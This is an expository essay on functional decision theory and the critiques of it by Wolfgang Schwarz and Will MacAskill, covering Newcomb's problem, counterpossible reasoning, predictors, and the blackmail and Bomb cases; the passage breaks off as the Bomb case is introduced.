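# Schwarz's and MacAskill's critiques of functional decision theory

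## Functional decision theory and its two critics

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), outside academic philosophy, and they offered FDT as a replacement for the two standard theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). Both standard theories use expected utility, which is the average value of a choice's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. According to CDT, one should choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. According to EDT, one should choose the act with the highest expected utility on the assumption that one performs it.

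Yudkowsky and Soares think of an agent's reasoning as computing a mathematical function, her decision function, which maps beliefs, goals and observations to choices. On their view, she should choose the output that would have the best overall results across everything that computes or accurately models that function, which can include things outside her head.

Two academic philosophers wrote the best-known critiques. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Wolfgang Schwarz published the referee report he had written on the paper for a journal. Will MacAskill posted *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) on LessWrong, a forum where the theory had many sympathisers.

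### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem in print in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts the million in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will take only that box. Her past predictions were right 99% of the time.

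A follower of EDT calculates how much money she should expect given each choice. If she takes only box B, the predictor has probably foreseen it, so she expects 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000 here, but they give the correct figure in the same calculation for FDT.) If she takes both boxes, she has a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, for an expected $11,000, so she takes only box B.

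A follower of CDT replies that nothing she does now can change what is in box B. Let p be the probability that it is full. Taking only box B is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. So she takes both. The predictor can follow this argument too, so box B is usually empty and she leaves with $1,000.

Neal (2026) notes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that the dispute has lasted fifty-seven years without a consensus. He defends two-boxing whenever the predictor relies on ordinary statistical patterns. He argues that CDT itself favours one box when a near-perfect predictor simulates the agent's thoughts, because the agent cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation.

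### One formula, three readings

Yudkowsky and Soares write all three theories as versions of a single formula:

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o)

Here a is an act, x is what the agent has observed, U(o) is the utility of an outcome o, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability of o in the hypothetical scenario where the agent does a after observing x. The whole dispute is about how the agent should construct that scenario, which the arrow represents.

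Followers of EDT read the arrow as ordinary conditional probability, the probability of o given x and given that the agent does a. Followers of CDT and FDT think this is the wrong probability to use. Suppose an agent can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Given that she took the $1, she probably had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she *were* to take the $1 in her actual situation, with no such buyer, she would end up with $99 less than if she took the $100.

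A follower of CDT therefore starts from a model of what causes what. She sets her act to a, recalculates everything that act affects, and leaves the rest unchanged, including the contents of box B. A follower of FDT instead sets the output of her decision function to a and recalculates whatever depends on that output.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Both know that they reason in the same way. A CDT agent holds her twin's choice fixed, sees that defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does, and defects, as does her twin. An FDT agent asks which choice her reasoning should produce, given that it will produce the same choice in both rooms, and she cooperates.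 An EDT agent also cooperates, but she does so because cooperating is evidence that her twin will cooperate too.

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin in the predictor's place, and David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent has something like a twin of her in mind, so the FDT agent treats the prediction as varying with her own output. She expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, so she takes one.

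### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "subjunctive dependence" for the link between physical systems whose behaviour depends on the same function. They give the example of two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure the other shows it too, even if the machines differ in design and neither influences the other. A fault in one would weaken the link without removing it, and they understand a predictor who is right only 99% of the time in the same way.

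Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down a calculator's answer, what she writes also depends on the sum. Coincidence does not count. The calculators in Paris and Tokyo may both happen to be pink, but if the scribe had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

Functional decision theory requires an agent to reason from a mathematical impossibility, because the agent has to consider what would happen if a function gave an output that it does not give. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this problem and have no satisfactory account of how the agent should do this.

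In return, they can tell a predictor from a lesion. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. People without it get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking itself is harmless and worth $1,000 to the agent, while not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. A follower of EDT refrains because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, whereas a follower of CDT smokes.

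The smoking lesion problem has the same probabilities as Newcomb's problem. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had argued in 1978 that a rational agent must therefore treat the cases alike, either taking both boxes and smoking or taking one box and refraining. An FDT agent takes one box and smokes. Because the predictor models her decision function and the lesion does not, the prediction changes with her output in the hypothetical scenarios she considers, but whether she gets cancer does not. Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction with a test that a causal decision theorist can accept. Before the predictor makes the forecast, a CDT agent would readily accept a binding commitment to take one box, but she would decline a commitment not to smoke because it would do nothing for her health.

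The smoking lesion problem is weaker evidence against EDT than it looks. It requires the agent to be unsure of her own desires, because if she could feel the craving, she would already have the bad news about the lesion, and smoking would add nothing to it. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this, call the problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) still uses it as a running example, on the grounds that it is relatively uncontroversial.

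Their replacement is the XOR blackmail problem. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor sends her a letter if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on reading it, or there are termites and she will not pay. An EDT agent who gets the letter pays because, given the letter, paying means there are no termites. MIRI's *New paper*, the post that announced the theory's main text, gives the FDT agent's reasoning. If her function outputs "pay", she loses $1,000,000 when there are termites (and gets no letter) and $1,000 when there are none. If it outputs "refuse", she loses $1,000,000 with termites and nothing without them. Whether there are termites does not depend on a prediction of her choice, so she refuses. This case needs no hidden desires and is a better argument that FDT is not just EDT under another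 name.

Because of the same distinction, an FDT agent does not always take one box. A companion paper, Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), describes a predictor who relies only on eye colour, in a world where 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this also takes both boxes. To decide, she needs some idea of how the predictor makes its predictions, as well as how accurate they are.

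### The transparent boxes

In each case so far, FDT has recommended the same act as one of its rivals, but in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem it differs from both. The agent can now see into box B, which the predictor filled if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind *on seeing both boxes full*. The agent sees that both are full. If she follows either CDT or EDT, she compares $1,001,000 for taking both boxes with $1,000,000 for taking only box B, and takes both.

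The FDT agent takes only box B. Because she sees the million, she is choosing her function's output for a full box, but she evaluates that output across every scenario that might have occurred, including those in which the box is empty. Suppose that she would take both boxes if she found box B empty. If her function's output for a full box is "one box", there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw this and she gets $1,000,000, and a 1% chance that the predictor erred and she gets $1,000, so her expected payoff is $990,010. If the output is "two boxes", box B is probably empty, and her expected payoff is $11,000.

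Yudkowsky and Soares admit that most people find this strange. They reply that it has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, where intuition often goes the other way. A driver will rescue a man dying in the desert only if she predicts that he will pay her $1,000 once he is safely in town. Many people think he should pay, though by then he has nothing to gain.

### Supposing an output and supposing an act

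According to Schwarz, an FDT agent weighing an option A supposes "FDT outputs A" for the problem in front of her, not "I do A". On his reading, this supposition covers far more than her own act, since if FDT recommended two boxes, every FDT agent in history would take two boxes in that problem. His first complaint as a referee was that Yudkowsky and Soares conflate the two suppositions. One can see why, since they explain the shared formula as describing a scenario where the agent performs the act, but their equation for FDT fixes the output of a function.

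Schwarz argues that if "I do A" were the right supposition, FDT would be a special case of CDT. Several causal theorists already define the value of an act by what would happen if the agent performed it, so the dispute would be about which ordinary conditionals are true. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have the weaker position in that dispute. If box B is in fact empty, the natural thing to say in English is that you would get an empty box if you took it alone, but they need it to be true that you would get a million dollars. Schwarz allows that with a very reliable predictor one can read the conditional their way, by reasoning back from a different choice to a different prediction. But the plain reading is still available, and they give no argument against it.

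Their own arithmetic supports him. In the transparent problem, the $990,010 for "one box" includes $10 from cases where the predictor erred, box B is empty and the agent takes both boxes. Those cases are consistent with supposing that her function *would* answer a full box with "one box", but not with supposing that she takes one box. Schwarz makes the point with blackmail, where an FDT agent values refusal largely for the scenarios in which nobody blackmails her and she has nothing to refuse.

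Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a representation theorem by James Joyce supports functional decision theory (FDT). According to the theorem, an agent whose preferences meet certain basic conditions will maximise expected utility. Schwarz doubts that the theorem applies to FDT, partly because the claim that the agent does some act A can be false on the supposition that FDT outputs A, which conflicts with the theorem's opening conditions.

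None of this refutes FDT. Schwarz's remedy is mostly to drop every claim about what would happen if the agent acted differently, and to define the theory by outputs throughout. Levinstein and Soares come close to this when they write the supposition as "MyAlgorithm(input) = a" and sum up the theory as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." MacAskill also noticed the difference between actions and outputs, but set it aside as unimportant for his purposes.

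### The report and the essay

Schwarz recommended that the unnamed journal accept a resubmission with major revisions. The paper had already been through one round of revision, and the editors rejected it. He does not normally publish his reports, but he made an exception because the authors were well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their theory had trouble gaining acceptance within it.

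He separates that explanation from his reasons for thinking the theory wrong: some of its verdicts strike him as "insane", and the claim that FDT agents get more utility does not persuade him. He grants that neither side can prove its case about the verdicts from neutral premises. He did not treat his disagreement as a reason against publication, remarking that published arguments rarely convince him.

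Schwarz agreed that the paper made a significant point, but he argued against publishing it because of flaws in the paper itself. He found it unclear about what the agent supposes and nearly silent on how to suppose the impossible, and he thought its talk of "outperforming" other theories had no settled meaning. He considered its attacks on CDT and EDT largely unoriginal, superficial or mistaken. For instance, the paper faults EDT over medical cases like the lesion without answering philosophers such as Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, who had defended EDT in those cases.

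Schwarz also objected that the paper did not discuss two close forerunners, Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory" and the proposal in David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*. This complaint does not quite fit the version that Yudkowsky and Soares posted online, which cites a 1994 article by Gauthier. The refereed text may have been different, since Schwarz quotes a sentence from it about which problems make a fair test, and that sentence is worded differently in the posted version. But the posted version only names Gauthier in a list of people with similar ideas, and it does not cite his book or mention Fisher. Schwarz's request to explain how FDT relates to the earlier proposals would therefore still apply.

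MacAskill's essay had a more casual origin. Carl Shulman had suggested to him a quick way to get at the disagreement between academic decision theorists and the rationality community around LessWrong. MacAskill posted the result on 13 September 2019. He warned that it was sloppier than a philosophy paper, described himself as not much of a decision theorist, and asked readers to take the effort as a sign of respect. His conclusion was harsher than Schwarz's, calling the theory's problems fatal to it in its current form. A reader of his draft explained in reply that FDT was meant as an umbrella term for the decision theories developed at MIRI and was vague partly by design. In saying so, the reader conceded that the FDT paper does not pin down a single theory.

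Although both pieces are informal, academic work on FDT now cites them. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* cites both for the theory's counterintuitive results.

The theory did reach a philosophy journal in another paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which the *Journal of Philosophy* published in May 2020. MIRI had released it in March 2017 and later explained that it grew out of material cut from early drafts of the longer paper. Levinstein and Soares write that intuitions about Newcomb's problem are too divided for it to decide the question, and they rest their argument mainly on cases in which Death predicts where a traveller will be.

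## What changes when a function's output is supposed to change

Levinstein and Soares concede in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that a full version of FDT needs a theory of logical counterfactuals and a theory of algorithmic similarity. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be true if some logical or mathematical truth were false. An FDT agent has to suppose such a truth false when she considers an output that her function does not give. She needs a theory of algorithmic similarity to work out what else in the world would change along with her output.

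### Supposing the impossible

Philosophers call the supposition of something impossible a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares regard their lack of an account of counterpossibles as FDT's main drawback relative to CDT, and Schwarz gives several reasons to think this drawback is serious.

He starts from the way mathematicians use impossible suppositions. To prove that there is no largest prime number, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. In such proofs they accept "if A were true, B would be true" whenever B follows from A. But anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Suppose FDT in fact recommends one box in Newcomb's problem. By this standard, if it recommended two boxes, box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars, so an agent who reasoned this way could not compare her options.

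MacAskill reaches a similar result by trying to picture a world where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. In the closest such world, he argues, either mathematics as a whole is radically different or every mathematical statement is true. Because the laws of nature rest on mathematics, he imagines this world without atoms or electrons, and therefore without anything of value. Yudkowsky and Soares don't want an agent to imagine such a world when she considers taking both boxes.

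Yudkowsky and Soares answer this version of the objection by comparing an agent's hypothetical scenarios to notes on scratch paper, which can leave almost everything out. The agent might write "my function outputs 'two boxes'", then "so the predictor expected two boxes", then "so box B is empty", and stop there without considering electrons. But this does not address Schwarz's worry, which is about which inferences she may write down and what entitles her to stop.

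Schwarz also worries that an agent who supposes a different output will end up with incoherent probabilities. She presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that her function does not give that output. In standard probability theory, whatever follows from a certainty is itself certain, so her revised numbers are not probabilities in the standard sense. This is Schwarz's other reason for doubting that Joyce's representation theorem covers FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the choice of hypothetical scenario as a free parameter in the theorem. Schwarz points out that it is not entirely free, since Joyce assumes that an agent's probabilities remain coherent when she supposes something. He objects to the claim that Joyce's theorem could be adapted straightforwardly to FDT, though he would not have minded if FDT had no such theorem.

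He also asks what happens to the function's other outputs. Someone who supposes that a particular match had been struck can leave most of the world as it was. A mathematical function has no time or place, so it is less clear what to hold fixed when supposing that its output is different. If FDT in fact outputs B in one problem and B′ in another, can an agent who supposes that it outputs A in the first still assume that it outputs B′ in the second? If she cannot, she may choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem. Yudkowsky and Soares set aside the question of how she identifies what depends on her output.

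### Can an agent do without a theory of counterpossibles?

Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. People also notice when others are predicting them and think about what their choices imply for those predictions. An FDT agent needs only this narrower skill.

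Their example shows that people can reason about a mathematical claim while unsure whether it is true. An agent who is still deliberating is in that position because she has not yet worked out what her function will output. Abram Demski, the MIRI researcher who had called FDT an umbrella term, argued this in his comments on MacAskill's draft, citing logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Logical induction keeps many of the virtues of ordinary probability without requiring certainty about everything that follows from what one knows. This partly answers the worry about incoherent probabilities, but the appeal to Joyce's theorem still fails because the theorem assumes ordinary probabilities.

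Demski admitted that logical induction had so far produced only something closer in spirit to EDT. It tells an agent what to expect if she *learns* that her function outputs "one box". The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog explains in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) why a defender of FDT cannot settle for this. Suppose the predictor only checks whether the agent has a gene that is common among two-boxers. Learning that her function outputs "one box" would be evidence that she lacks the gene, so she would take one box. By the same reasoning, she would refrain from smoking in the smoking lesion problem, which is the verdict that FDT's defenders hold against EDT. Considering only what she would learn about other algorithms does not help, because one can add an algorithm that checks for the lesion and harms whoever has it.

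Demski's other example was modal UDT, a model in which an action counts as possible, roughly, if the agent cannot prove that she will not take it. She will take only one action, but several can be possible in this sense, and what she can prove determines what she expects from each. Modal UDT is a toy model, but it is precisely defined, so it shows that an agent can reason about a choice that is already mathematically settled without every conclusion following. Demski found it a bit awkward to call it a version of FDT, because it does not use the diagrams of dependence between functions that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on.

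To avoid supposing something impossible, the agent could suppose something false but possible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant of their theory in which she asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. She goes through a list of functions, finds the one that would serve her best, and copies its choice. They reject this variant because the predictor has modelled her actual function. For the prediction to match her choice, she would have to suppose that the predictor's model of her actual function behaved like a model of the other one, which is again impossible.

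Schwarz suggests a similar supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem", and wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares did not use it. Their argument against the variant does not refute this one. If the agent had been a different kind of person all along, a predictor who studied her would have made a different prediction, and no mathematics would have to change. The impossible supposition that the function's output is different matters more when there is no such causal link. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two species that independently arrive at the same decision theory. If a member of one species had been a different kind of agent, the other species would have gone on as before, so Schwarz's supposition would give her no reason to cooperate with them.

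### Whether causal decision theory has the same problem

Demski described the difficulty of defining logical counterfactuals as "so grave as to seem (to me, at present) to be damning", provided that some other approach could avoid it, but he thought none could. Yudkowsky and Soares had claimed that a CDT agent also imagines something impossible, because she imagines her physical action changing while her decision function's behaviour stays the same.

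Schwarz replies, "Who says that?" When a causal decision theorist considers what would happen if she took one box, he expects her to imagine a scenario in which her decision function outputs "one box". He says that the versions of CDT by Lewis, Joyce and Brian Skyrms certainly do not rely on impossible suppositions, and that Judea Pearl's version, the only one Yudkowsky and Soares mention, plausibly does not either.

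Demski also argued, more generally, that physics is math, so a supposition about a physical event is ultimately a supposition about mathematics. Another commenter replied that one can describe a physical system with equations and still ask what would happen if its state suddenly changed. Such a change would violate a law of nature, but the question has a well-defined answer. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument.

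Demski did not withdraw his other points. EDT runs into trouble when an agent can prove what she will do, because she then has to ask what to expect if she does something she knows she won't do. CDT takes the causal structure of a problem as given, just as FDT takes the logical structure as given, and a robot facing an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to learn that it controls the copy than that the two are causally independent. These are real difficulties for EDT and CDT, but they do not show that a CDT agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood. So on Demski's own terms, the problem now counts more heavily against FDT than he first allowed.

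### A predictor who goes by nationality

Even if an FDT agent could safely imagine her function giving a different output, she would still have to decide what else to change. MacAskill describes a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. This predictor does not run the agent's algorithm or anything like it.

An EDT agent cares only about how accurate the predictions are. If the predictions are right with probability p whichever choice she makes, she expects p × $1,000,000 from taking one box and (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000 from taking both. She therefore takes one box if p is above 50.05%. An FDT agent treats the link between nationality and choice as a mere statistical regularity, so she holds the prediction fixed and takes both boxes, as a CDT agent would.

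MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people are like this, so FDT would recommend taking both boxes in the vast majority of Newcomb problems. But the appeal of taking one box was supposed to be a main reason for accepting FDT. A defender could insist that the prediction subjunctively depends on the agent's choice anyway. MacAskill replies that nobody can check this without an account of that dependence, and that the lack of one makes FDT "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note".

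Most defenders accept the verdict that taking both boxes is correct. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, a 2021 reply to MacAskill, takes this view and dismisses the question of what originally motivated the theory. An English agent cannot make the predictor think she is Scottish by leaving $1,000 behind. Levinstein and Soares had made the same point about the predictor who relies on eye colour.

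One commenter added that EDT may agree. Suppose the predictor always fills box B for Scots and never for the English. An agent who knows she is English then knows the box is empty, and taking one box would give her no evidence that it is full. The same holds if the predictor makes random errors, as long as nationality is the only other thing that affects whether the box is filled. The 50.05% threshold therefore applies only to an agent who does not know her nationality, or does not know that the predictor uses it. For any other agent, EDT, CDT and FDT agree, so the example gives no reason to prefer EDT or CDT to FDT.

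This reply answers the objection about nationality, but MacAskill's point was broader. In Newcomb's problem, we are told how often the predictor is right, and many people find that enough reason to take one box. It is not enough for an FDT agent, and ordinary human predictors are hard for her to classify. In the comments on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a 2026 defence of FDT, one reader argued that an FDT agent would not pay a human driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, because the driver goes by things like facial expressions and does not run the agent's algorithm. Another reader answered that a human driver is probably a pretty good predictor of a human passenger. But if accuracy were enough, an FDT agent should also take one box against the predictor who goes by nationality. Defenders who take both boxes in that case still have to explain why the driver is different, and Parfit's hitchhiker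 is one of their main arguments for the theory.

### The jump from lesion to predictor

MacAskill also argues that there is no sharp line between a statistical regularity and a prediction. In his example, a physical condition S, like the lesion, makes people tend to take one box and also causes money to appear in box B. An FDT agent takes both boxes. In a second version, S affects the money through another person, who looks at S, sees that it will make the agent take one box, and therefore puts money in box B. MacAskill presumes that an FDT agent would then take one box, and he finds it arbitrary that an intermediary matters so much.

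He is probably wrong about the verdict. A commenter who worked at MIRI pointed out that S still comes before the agent's decision and does not depend on it. Reading S is like reading a passport, and an FDT agent would take both boxes in either case.

MacAskill's second version is harder to answer. He imagines a series of cases in which S itself gradually becomes more complicated until it is a full-blown predictor. At some point a tiny change in its physical makeup must switch FDT's recommendation from two boxes to one.

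Several commenters replied that every rule for maximising something has jumps like this. A traveller who always picks the cheaper of two hotels will switch abruptly when its slowly rising price passes the other's. Demski made the same point about CDT, whose recommendation can flip when the probability that one causal structure holds rather than another changes slightly.

The comparison works only if dependence comes in degrees. At the price where the traveller switches, the hotels are almost equally good. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, taking one box is worth $979,000 more than taking both if the prediction depends on the agent's function, and $1,000 less if it does not. If dependence is all or nothing, the value she assigns to taking one box rather than both changes by $980,000 between two neighbouring cases in MacAskill's series. But if she is unsure whether the prediction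 depends on her function, she can weight the two figures by their probabilities. She will then switch to taking one box when the probability of dependence passes 1 in 980, where the options are equally good, as with the hotels.

So the reply succeeds for an agent who is uncertain how the predictor works. It does not cover MacAskill's case if she knows everything about the physical makeup of S and is unsure only whether S counts as running her function. To cover that case, the reply needs dependence itself to be partial. Demski sketched how dependence might be partial, using the example of a Scot who takes both boxes partly because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots grew up with. If she imagines deciding differently, perhaps she should imagine that those 10% would decide differently too, which would slightly change the statistics that the predictor relies on. But he gave no general way to measure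 partial dependence.

### When two systems run the same algorithm

MacAskill's deepest objection is that there may be no fact about which systems run the agent's function. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same thing in both places, the foreign calculator computes the sum and outputs its negative. If people there put the sign on positive numbers instead of negative ones, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. He thinks that whether the two physical processes run the same algorithm depends on how someone chooses to interpret them. The same would apply to an agent and a predictor's simulation of her, so FDT would recommend taking one box under one interpretation and two boxes under another.

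One reply is that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a fixed relabelling turns one's behaviour into the other's, and that FDT needs nothing more. If an agent's simulation answers in French, she can still match "one box" with "une boîte" and choose between that pair and the pair for two boxes. This resolves the calculator case, because anyone who knows the relabelling can work out one display from the other without deciding what the minus sign really means.

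However, if any relabelling is allowed, a great many physical processes will match the agent's function, which makes another of MacAskill's worries more pressing. MacAskill imagines that some part of the US economy happens to match it, so an agent who supposes a different output must also suppose a different economy. Demski agreed that a successful account must not have this consequence, and he called it one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. He was less troubled by indeterminacy itself, because Bayesians already accept that the probabilities in a decision problem are subjective, though he granted that more indeterminacy is worse.

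*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, posted in July 2026, offers a way to narrow the field. It concedes that FDT as originally stated relies on counterpossible reasoning and an undefined notion of sameness, and it replaces both with a procedure:

1. The agent works out what CDT recommends and what she can expect from it.
2. She looks for parts of the world that are probably isomorphic to her own decision process, using ordinary methods such as comparing code, trying many inputs, and testing a predictor in randomised trials.
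3. For each candidate, she finds the choice that would be best if the matching process changed along with her own, and weights the result by the probability that the match is real.
4. She adopts the best such choice if it beats CDT's, and otherwise follows CDT.

The match can be partial. For example, two negotiators might be isomorphic only in how they respond to a low offer. But the agent must be able to exploit the match, which means she must know how a change in her choices would affect the world through it. Nobody has proposed a plausible match of this kind between a person's brain and the US economy, so the agent can ignore the economy.

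This is a better answer to MacAskill than the appeal to isomorphism alone. It also avoids much of the trouble with counterpossibles, because the agent can suppose that her own physical process and the one that matches it both behave differently from how they actually do, without supposing that any mathematical truth is false. The drawback is that the right choice now depends on her ability to find and test the matches, so two agents in the same situation may rightly choose differently. According to the post itself, the procedure can also fail against a predictor who rewards her for choosing her second-best option.

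### Two methods that always agree

Bentham's Bulldog has an argument that would apply even if defenders of FDT could say exactly which systems run the same algorithm. In the example, a gene correlates 99.9% with taking both boxes. One predictor puts $3,000 in the first box if the agent lacks the gene and otherwise leaves it empty. The second box holds $1,000. Another predictor uses a simulation of the agent instead, and puts $3,000 in the first box if the simulation takes only that box. The simulation is also 99.9% accurate and is wrong in exactly the same cases as the gene, so the two methods always give the same prediction. According to Bentham's Bulldog, an FDT agent takes both boxes when the predictor uses the gene but only the first box when the predictor uses the simulation.

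This violates the principle, very obvious to Bentham's Bulldog, that if two methods always make the same predictions, it should not matter which one the predictor used. Suppose both methods send a signal, and whichever arrives first determines what goes in the box. Since the signals always agree, it seems absurd for the agent to care which one was faster.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts the pair of verdicts that the principle rules out, though it does not discuss the principle. Its agent takes both boxes when the prediction comes from a gene and one box when it comes from a simulation. A defender can reply that the word "always" is ambiguous. The agent's choice does not affect her genes. If the simulation would still have matched her genes had her function given a different output, its result does not depend on her function either, and an FDT agent takes both boxes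 in both cases. If the simulation's result would have changed with her output, it would have disagreed with the gene. In that case the two methods agree in everything that actually happens, but not in the scenarios she compares when she decides.

Causal decision theorists already draw this kind of distinction. Suppose one lamp is wired to a button and another runs on a timer, and by luck the timer has switched its lamp on only and always when someone pressed the button. The two lamps have always agreed, but only the first gives anyone a reason to press the button. Now suppose a third lamp is controlled by whichever signal arrives first, the button's or the timer's. It would matter which was faster, because the two signals would disagree if the person did not press the button. So the principle is not obvious if "always" means only "in every actual case", and FDT does not violate it if "always"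 includes hypothetical cases.

Everyone understands the claim that the wired lamp would have stayed dark if nobody had pressed the button. To claim that the simulation would have come out differently if the agent's function had given a different output, a defender of FDT still needs either a theory of counterpossibles or a substitute such as the July 2026 procedure. Under that procedure, the agent could look for randomised trials in which people's choices no longer followed their genes, and check whether the simulation followed the choices or the genes.

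## The verdicts on Blackmail and Bomb

Schwarz and MacAskill would reject FDT because of what it tells people to do, even if its defenders could say exactly what depends on an agent's decision function. Each describes someone who can avoid a disaster by paying a trivial sum but who, if she follows FDT, knowingly chooses the disaster.

### Paying a blackmailer $1

Schwarz imagines someone whose indiscretion would ruin her if it became public. A blackmailer offers to keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He predicts people's reactions extremely reliably, though not infallibly, and tends to leave alone those who would refuse. The victim is certain she will never face anything similar again, so refusing would not deter future blackmailers. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay. He says FDT tells her to refuse, because people who refuse seldom receive such demands. He asks how that could matter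 to someone who has already received one.

Whether FDT gives this verdict depends on the numbers. Let R be the victim's loss if she is exposed, m the amount the blackmailer demands, and e the probability that he mispredicts her response, which is the same whether she would pay or refuse. Assume he makes his demand only if he expects her to pay.

- If her function outputs "pay", he foresees this with probability 1 − e and she loses m. Her expected loss is (1 − e)m.
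- If her function outputs "refuse", he wrongly expects payment with probability e and she loses R. Her expected loss is eR.

An FDT agent therefore refuses when eR is less than (1 − e)m, that is, when e is less than m/(R + m). If exposure would cost her $100,000 and the demand is $1, she refuses only if the blackmailer errs less than about once in 100,000 cases. If the blackmailer is right 99% of the time, like the predictor in Newcomb's problem, refusing would cost her $1,000 on average and paying would cost 99 cents, so she pays. She would refuse this blackmailer only if he demanded more than about $1,010.

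These figures help to judge an exchange in the comments on Schwarz's post in October 2022. A commenter whom Schwarz addresses as James accused him of major mistakes, including one about this case. James argued that an FDT agent will pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough, such as $1 against a loss of $100,000. His blackmailer errs in a slightly different way, by sometimes making the demand without considering how the victim would respond. If the blackmailer otherwise predicts perfectly, a refuser loses $100,000 whenever he does this, while a payer always loses $1. Paying is therefore better if the blackmailer makes this error in more than 1 in 100,000 cases, the same threshold as before.

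Schwarz replied that FDT may indeed recommend paying, but that there is some highly reliable blackmailer it recommends refusing to pay. He was right, and his example still works. But James had a point about the wording, because the clarification he quoted said only that the blackmailer was not infallible. It now adds "extremely reliable", which the example requires because an FDT agent would pay $1 to most blackmailers who are merely good judges of character.

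### Whether an FDT agent could receive the demand

Some defenders reply that nobody would blackmail an FDT agent. *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, a LessWrong discussion from January 2019, opens with this argument. Its first contributor claims that Schwarz's example is logically inconsistent, and that failing in situations that cannot happen doesn't count against a theory.

This is correct if the blackmailer is a perfect predictor, because when e is zero, someone who would refuse never receives a demand. But Schwarz told a reader of his blog who made the same argument that he had meant fallible predictors throughout. Others on LessWrong pointed out that a blackmailer might not know that his victim follows FDT, might predict badly, or might not care that the outcome will be bad. One of them added that Yudkowsky and Soares begin their own blackmail problem with a perfect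 predictor, but then also recommend refusing one that is very reliable though imperfect. The first contributor conceded that other versions of the problem were possible.

A LessWrong user called dxu offered a subtler reply in the same discussion. Suppose a superintelligence gives you $500 if it predicts that you would beat Kasparov at chess. The money depends on a game that never takes place. Similarly, whether a blackmailer makes a demand depends on how his victim would respond to one. So the person reading the demand in Schwarz's story may be only the hypothetical victim whose response the blackmailer is working out. According to dxu, she is almost certainly real if she pays, but very probably hypothetical if she refuses, in which case her refusal protects the real person from blackmail.

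Schwarz replied in May 2020 that he is sure he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He could see what dxu probably meant, but saw no argument that it mattered to rational choice. Another participant on LessWrong objected that people can doubt whether they are in a simulation, but not whether they exist. If the blackmailer actually created a conscious copy of his victim, and the copy cared about the original, CDT could recommend refusing too. The victim might be the copy, and if she were, her refusal would cause the blackmailer to leave the original alone.

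So dxu's reply either requires the victim to doubt her own existence or relies on a consideration that a CDT agent can also use. The chess example shows that a payoff can depend on what someone would do in a situation that never arises, but Schwarz had not denied this. When the blackmailer is fallible, a few people who would refuse still receive real demands, and dxu gives them no independent reason to refuse.

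Schwarz concedes that calling FDT's verdict insane is "not much of an objection", because he has no neutral premise from which to prove his own verdict. MacAskill tries to provide such a premise.

### Bomb and Guaranteed Payoffs

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* starts from a principle that MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain which state the world is in and what each option would yield, she should choose the option that yields the most. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this principle, since an agent who faces no uncertainty doesn't need expected utility. He describes a case he calls Bomb to show that FDT violates it.

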